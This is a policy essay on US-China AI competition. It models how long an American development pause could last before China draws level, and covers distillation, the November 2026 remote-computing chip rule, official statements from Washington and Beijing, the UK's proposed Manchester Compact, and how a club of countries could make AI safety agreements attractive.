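Suppose Chinese developers are *G* months behind, and a share *d* of their speed comes from fresh American models. If American companies stop work for *D* months, the gap afterwards is

***G* − (1 − *d*)*D*.**

The gap is measured between the best American model, released or not, and the best Chinese one. If the gap is 7 months and American companies stop development for 6, it falls to 1 month if Chinese progress doesn't depend on American models. If half of that progress does, Chinese companies advance by only 3 months during the stop, and the gap is still 4 months. The table compares this stop with a delay that applies only to releases.

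| | Chinese speed doesn't depend on American models | Half of it does |
|---|---|---|
| **American companies stop work for six months** | 1 month | 4 months |
| **They keep working but release nothing new for six months** | 7 months | 10 months |
| **Longest stop before China draws level** | 7 months | 14 months |

The right-hand column is probably too favourable to the United States. A Chinese company that is seven months behind still has seven months' worth of released American models to learn from, so the lack of new ones wouldn't affect it immediately. Customers would also see a smaller gap than the table shows, because they can't buy models that developers are holding back.

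Blocking distillation before a slowdown doesn't add much to these numbers. It might raise the gap to 13.5 months, but Chinese progress would then no longer depend on American models, so a stop could last 13.5 months instead of 14. Blocking distillation now and slowing down later both hold rivals back by limiting what they can copy, so the United States can't add the two benefits together.

Events in November suggest that some dependence is real. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, a Reuters report in The Business Times, cites anonymous sources who say that Z.ai missed its November date for GLM-5.5 partly because safeguards against distillation had improved. They also say that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing. Chip curbs and distillation safeguards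 were both affecting the companies at the time. Z.ai also released a smaller model that month, which it claims matches models three or four times its size.

China's commerce ministry denied accusations that Chinese companies had distilled American models, while arguing that distillation is common in both China and the United States, according to CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*. Moonshot also disputes the accusation, saying its Kimi K3 model improved because of changes to its architecture.

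Under either assumption, the United States could stop for about a year at most without losing its lead. Whether that is enough depends on how long it takes to make advanced AI safe. Lifland expects it to take many years, even with AI speeding up the research, so he thinks an international agreement is likely necessary. Someone who thinks one more year of safety research would be enough could accept an American law alone.

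### The chip rule of 16 November

The United States has also tried to slow the outsiders directly. It had restricted sales of advanced chips to China for years, but Chinese companies could rent the same chips in other countries. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of AI chips, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). On 16 November 2026, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released a rule to ensure that its restrictions "cannot be circumvented through remote computing arrangements involving data centers in third countries".

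Under the rule, suppliers need a licence to provide advanced chips to a data centre anywhere that gives a company headquartered in China, or in certain other countries, access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". The limit also applies across linked data centres, and chips already installed can fall under the rule if their use changes, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). A TechCrunch estimate in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts 12 million units at about 750 Nvidia H100s. At 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second each, 750 H100s could repeat DeepSeek-V3's training in about four months. The limit therefore seriously hinders training a new flagship model, but not an older one.

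Shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need licences too, with an exception for some American companies. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates, which has its own exceptions. The rule took effect on 19 November. Some data centres that already serve Chinese companies have until 17 February 2027 to get permission, and BIS will consider each request separately, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026).

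### What Washington and Beijing say about slowing down

Trump told the United Nations in September that the United States "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme of control" for AI. He added, "We will only encourage super intelligence" (LBC, *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments*). The week before, he had called efforts to slow AI down a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China get ahead (The Korea Times, *Beijing bristles at AI executive's 'fearmongering' about China*, 2026). In Shenzhen in November he again opposed global regulation, though he said AI has harmful elements that need careful management (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026).

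Beijing wants global AI rules but doesn't want to slow AI development. After Amodei's September essay, foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun warned that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt AI governance, and called for the "open and inclusive development of AI" (Xinhua, *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance*, 2026). In July, Xi had presented AI governance as a global effort and objected to the "overstretching" of national security (Ng and Chan, *Xi offers AI olive branch to the world*, 2026).

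In August a social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster wrote that, before talks, the United States must prove that its companies are subject to the same safety, disclosure and audit rules, according to Deccan Chronicle's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026). The account doesn't formally speak for the government, but its demand would be easy to build into an agreement because it is for equal duties and proof.

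Kendra Schaefer, who follows Chinese technology policy at the consultancy Trivium, thinks Beijing takes AI risk seriously but won't accept that its own progress is the problem. In the Trivium China Podcast episode *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*, she suggests that a major security incident could change Beijing's policy on open-weight models. Judging by China's conduct over COVID-19, she expects Beijing would then restrict the models without telling others what had happened. Her prediction is a bad sign for the incident channel the two governments are still discussing.

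### Chip controls as pressure or obstacle

Amodei thinks chip controls and talks with China complement each other. In his September essay, he wrote that "global pacing will require cooperation with China", but he also asked Washington to "not sell powerful AI chips or semiconductor manufacturing equipment to China" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). He reasons that democracies can slow down only by as much as they are ahead, so a bigger lead gives them more time for safety, and talks can extend the slowdown to everyone. He also asked for a crackdown on remote access to data centres, which the November rule provides.

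Critics reply that each side sees the other's precautions as aggression. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* makes this argument against Amodei, using the concept of the security dilemma from international relations. If Washington cuts off chips to gain time for safety research, Beijing sees an attempt to keep China weak and speeds up. The state-run *Global Times* read his essay this way, calling it a "Cold War playbook" (Business Standard's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026)). Chip controls also give Chinese policymakers a reason to build a fully self-reliant chip industry, a goal that Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI “race”?* (2026) discusses, and the controls will stop working if they succeed.

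The November rule was a small test of these arguments. Beijing threatened countermeasures on 17 November, but Trump and Xi met two days later as planned. China's account of the meeting didn't mention chips, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Chip controls therefore don't prevent the two governments from talking, though they may still prevent an agreement that requires each to show the other its data centres.

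China can also retaliate. NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* points out that China controls supplies of rare earths, which American weapons need, and makes many components for American data centres. The current trade truce expires on 10 January 2027, about five weeks before the licence deadline for overseas data centres.

In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib (2026) argues that China will never agree to a deal that keeps it permanently in second place, and that the United States must be prepared to threaten to throttle China to encourage a mutual deal. The threat works only if the pressure stops when China agrees. That is hard to reconcile with Amodei's wish to keep the democracies' lead as large as possible, because a government determined to keep its chip controls can't offer to lift them. If Washington said which controls it would relax in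 return for which inspections, Beijing would at least have an offer to negotiate over.

A country that keeps seeking a bigger lead may also never decide that it is far enough ahead to slow down. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian reports that nobody she asked in Washington had a clear answer about how far ahead the United States would have to be before it could do so. She thinks that fear of China keeps increasing the lead people want. For example, they point out that China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, although its AI companies lack chips rather than electricity. They also worry about Chinese researchers going home, although 87 of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019 still worked at one in 2025. A government could avoid this problem by naming in advance the lead at which it would adopt a cap or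 a waiting period.

### The Manchester Compact

Other governments can act without the United States and China. Just before the UN meeting in September, leaders of more than 20 mostly European countries called for binding safety measures for advanced AI. Norway and Finland led the initiative, and Germany, Canada and Ireland supported it. Neither the United States nor China endorsed it, according to The Journal's *Burnham wants UK to lead on developing AI safety* (2026).

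Britain stayed out. Its prime minister, Andy Burnham, told the UN that he wanted Britain to be an "honest broker" for "a single set of global principles and standards". On 30 November he told a parliamentary committee that countries must "draw a line in the sand" and keep humans in control of AI. Britain chairs the G20 group of major economies in 2027, and he wants its members to agree on a "Manchester Compact". 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* lists four guardrails:

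1. AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in
2. developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents
3. independent experts can check how developers manage those risks
4. AI serves the public good, and bad actors can't get hold of it

None of the four duties limits how capable a model may become or how fast it may improve. This makes the compact easier to sign, and both the United States and China are in the G20. But Trump has rejected global control of AI, so the text would probably have to be voluntary to get his signature. The duties to report incidents and admit experts are close to what American companies have already promised.

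The Manchester summit is on 27 and 28 November 2027, but Burnham warned that waiting until then would be too late, according to *UK's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). He wants work to start at once. The UK's AI Security Institute is due to publish proposed technical standards before the G20 meets in Miami in December 2026. The institute says it is "highly uncertain" about the pace of progress (IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards*). That uncertainty is a reason to have standards ready early, since 2027 may be too late.

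### What a club can offer

If a small group of countries makes AI safer, the countries that refused to join benefit too. To attract members, the group has to offer something it can withhold from outsiders. The Montreal Protocol did this by barring members from importing the main ozone-destroying chemicals from non-members. From 1990 it also had a fund to help poorer members switch to substitutes.

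An AI club could offer its members reliable access to the best models. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on a Tuesday in June 2026, and it was offline by Friday. The Commerce Department had sent a private letter restricting access from abroad and by foreign nationals in the United States, according to ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod*. A government that plans to run its tax office or hospitals on American AI would concede a lot for a promise that it won't be cut off this way. Only the United States can make that promise, so a club of European countries would have to offer other benefits, such as shared testing or joint purchases of computing power.

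Britain has not joined the Norwegian initiative. Its AI Security Institute has special access to American models, and Burnham has offered the institute's expertise to other countries. The former minister Darren Jones said this access was partly why the government wanted to stay in step with Washington, and he criticised the government for not joining the initiative.

Small states without frontier developers lose little by accepting a limit on training frontier models, since they weren't going to train them anyway. States that host data centres have more to lose. If Malaysia turns away Chinese customers, it loses rent, and if it tolerates evasion of the November rule, the United States may restrict its exports. Friendly countries can also lose from rules they had no part in writing. Israeli chip designers, for example, can't get one of the two approved statuses that exempt their chips from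 a licence requirement. The Netherlands and Taiwan are in a stronger position because the most advanced chips depend on Dutch machines and Taiwanese factories.

China competes with the United States by making its own offers to other countries. Its developers give away open-weight models, and China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026) says it helps countries in the Global South build up their own AI capacity. Huawei has bid to build data centres for the Egyptian government, and Washington has hurried to make a counteroffer. Such offers can change whether a country should join an American-led club. Suppose a country would gain 5 in models and chips by joining, and lose 4 through reduced Chinese business and new restrictions. It should join, for a net gain of 1. But if Beijing offers free models and cheap data centres worth 2 to countries that stay out, it should stay out. Competition between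 the two powers helps small states get better terms, but it also makes it harder to spread strict limits.

Companies can also try to avoid a club's rules. Moonshot has stepped up its efforts to rent computing in Europe. A club that includes the countries with large data centres can influence such a company even without legal authority over its researchers, because the company has to train its models somewhere. That influence will last only as long as Chinese companies need foreign chips. Paul Triolo of the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group told VOA that 2027 will be "a critical year" for learning whether Chinese hardware can sustain long training runs at close to the performance of leading Western developers.
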